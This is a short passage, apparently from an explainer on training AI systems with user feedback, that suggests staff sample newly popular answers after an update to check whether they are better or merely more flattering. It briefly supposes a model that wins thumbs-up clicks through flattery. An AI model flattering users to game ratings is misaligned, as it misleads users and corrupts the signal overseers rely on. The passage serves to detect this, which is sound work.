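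Feedback that fails one of these conditions can still help a company find faults if the company investigates before training on the ratings. For example, if thumbs-up clicks rise sharply after an update, staff could read a random sample of the newly popular answers to see whether they are better or just more flattering.
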